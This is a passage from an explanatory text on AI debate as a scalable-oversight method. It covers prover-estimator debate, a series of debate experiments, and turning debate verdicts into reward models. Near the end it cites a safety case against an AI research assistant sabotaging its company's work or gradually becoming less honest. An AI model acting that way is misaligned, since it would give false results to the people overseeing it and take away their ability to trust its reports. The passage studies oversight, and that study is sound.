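The same three researchers addressed this case in 2025 with prover-estimator debate. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. The prover can then challenge an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. If nobody can tell the false step from the true ones, the estimator can lower its estimate for all of them, and the prover has no particular estimate to attack.

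Suppose an argument depends on all of its 1,000 steps. If the estimator gives each step a probability of 99.9 per cent and the steps are independent, the argument has a 37 per cent chance of being right. At 99.99 per cent per step, it would have a 90 per cent chance. The verdict depends on differences in probability too small for any real estimator to judge reliably. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable, so that small changes in the estimates don't change the conclusion. Under this condition, the honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent. Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments. A mathematical proof usually isn't stable, since one wrong step can ruin it, but an argument for a historical conclusion might be if it rests on many independent documents.

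### Experiments with debate

Most experiments have tested short debates between existing models rather than the strategies in the theorems. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help. But the debaters' advantage over the judges was access to the text. An expert with a hard scientific question usually has the relevant documents but lacks the time or skill to analyse them. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested both situations in the same year. Debate clearly helped weaker models judge stronger ones when the judge lacked the text, but the results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

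Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) asked people to assess disputed claims about COVID-19. People's judgements were about 10 per cent more accurate after a debate between two AI advisers than after a conversation with a single adviser. Debate helped people with mainstream views most, but it also helped sceptics. This is a more realistic test of debate because the judges' own beliefs could bias their assessments.

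Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) studied how well oversight works as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system grows. They measured ability in Elo points, the scale used in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead should score about 91 per cent. They estimated that an overseer 400 points weaker than the system would succeed in 52 per cent of debates. In three other games, including one in which the overseer had to find a hidden flaw in computer code, the figure was 14 per cent or less. Even in debate, a judge who is right only about half the time would not be a safe source of training rewards.

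Prover-estimator debate also needs debaters that give well-calibrated probabilities. In another experiment from 2025, Pradyumna Shyama Prasad and Minh Nhat Nguyen asked debating models how likely they were to win. The average answer was about 73 per cent at the start and 83 per cent by the end, although two opponents' chances cannot add up to more than 100 per cent. Judging one's own chances differs from judging a step in an argument, and training could improve both, but current models may not be good estimators without that training.

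These experiments used questions that a few short speeches could cover, so they show whether debate helps an ordinary judge, but not whether an honest debater could defeat a million-step argument.

### From verdicts back to a fast score

A debate needs several runs of large models and some of the judge's time, so developers cannot hold one for every answer they want to score. They would probably train a reward model on the verdicts instead, which is another form of distillation. If the verdicts are right 95 per cent of the time and the reward model agrees with 95 per cent of them, it may be wrong about as many as 10 per cent of ordinary answers. Better verdicts give the reward model better training data, but best-of-n would still favour answers that the reward model overrates, so developers need to limit how strongly they select by its scores.

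Developers can also keep holding debates about a sample of the system's answers and update the reward model with the results. In 2025, Marie Buhl and colleagues, some of them at AISI, outlined how a developer might use debate to argue that an AI research assistant won't sabotage its company's work. Their argument requires training to continue during use so that the assistant doesn't gradually become less honest. It also requires a setting that can tolerate some errors. A company can repeat an experiment if the assistant reports a false result, but occasional debates offer little protection against a single irreversible action.
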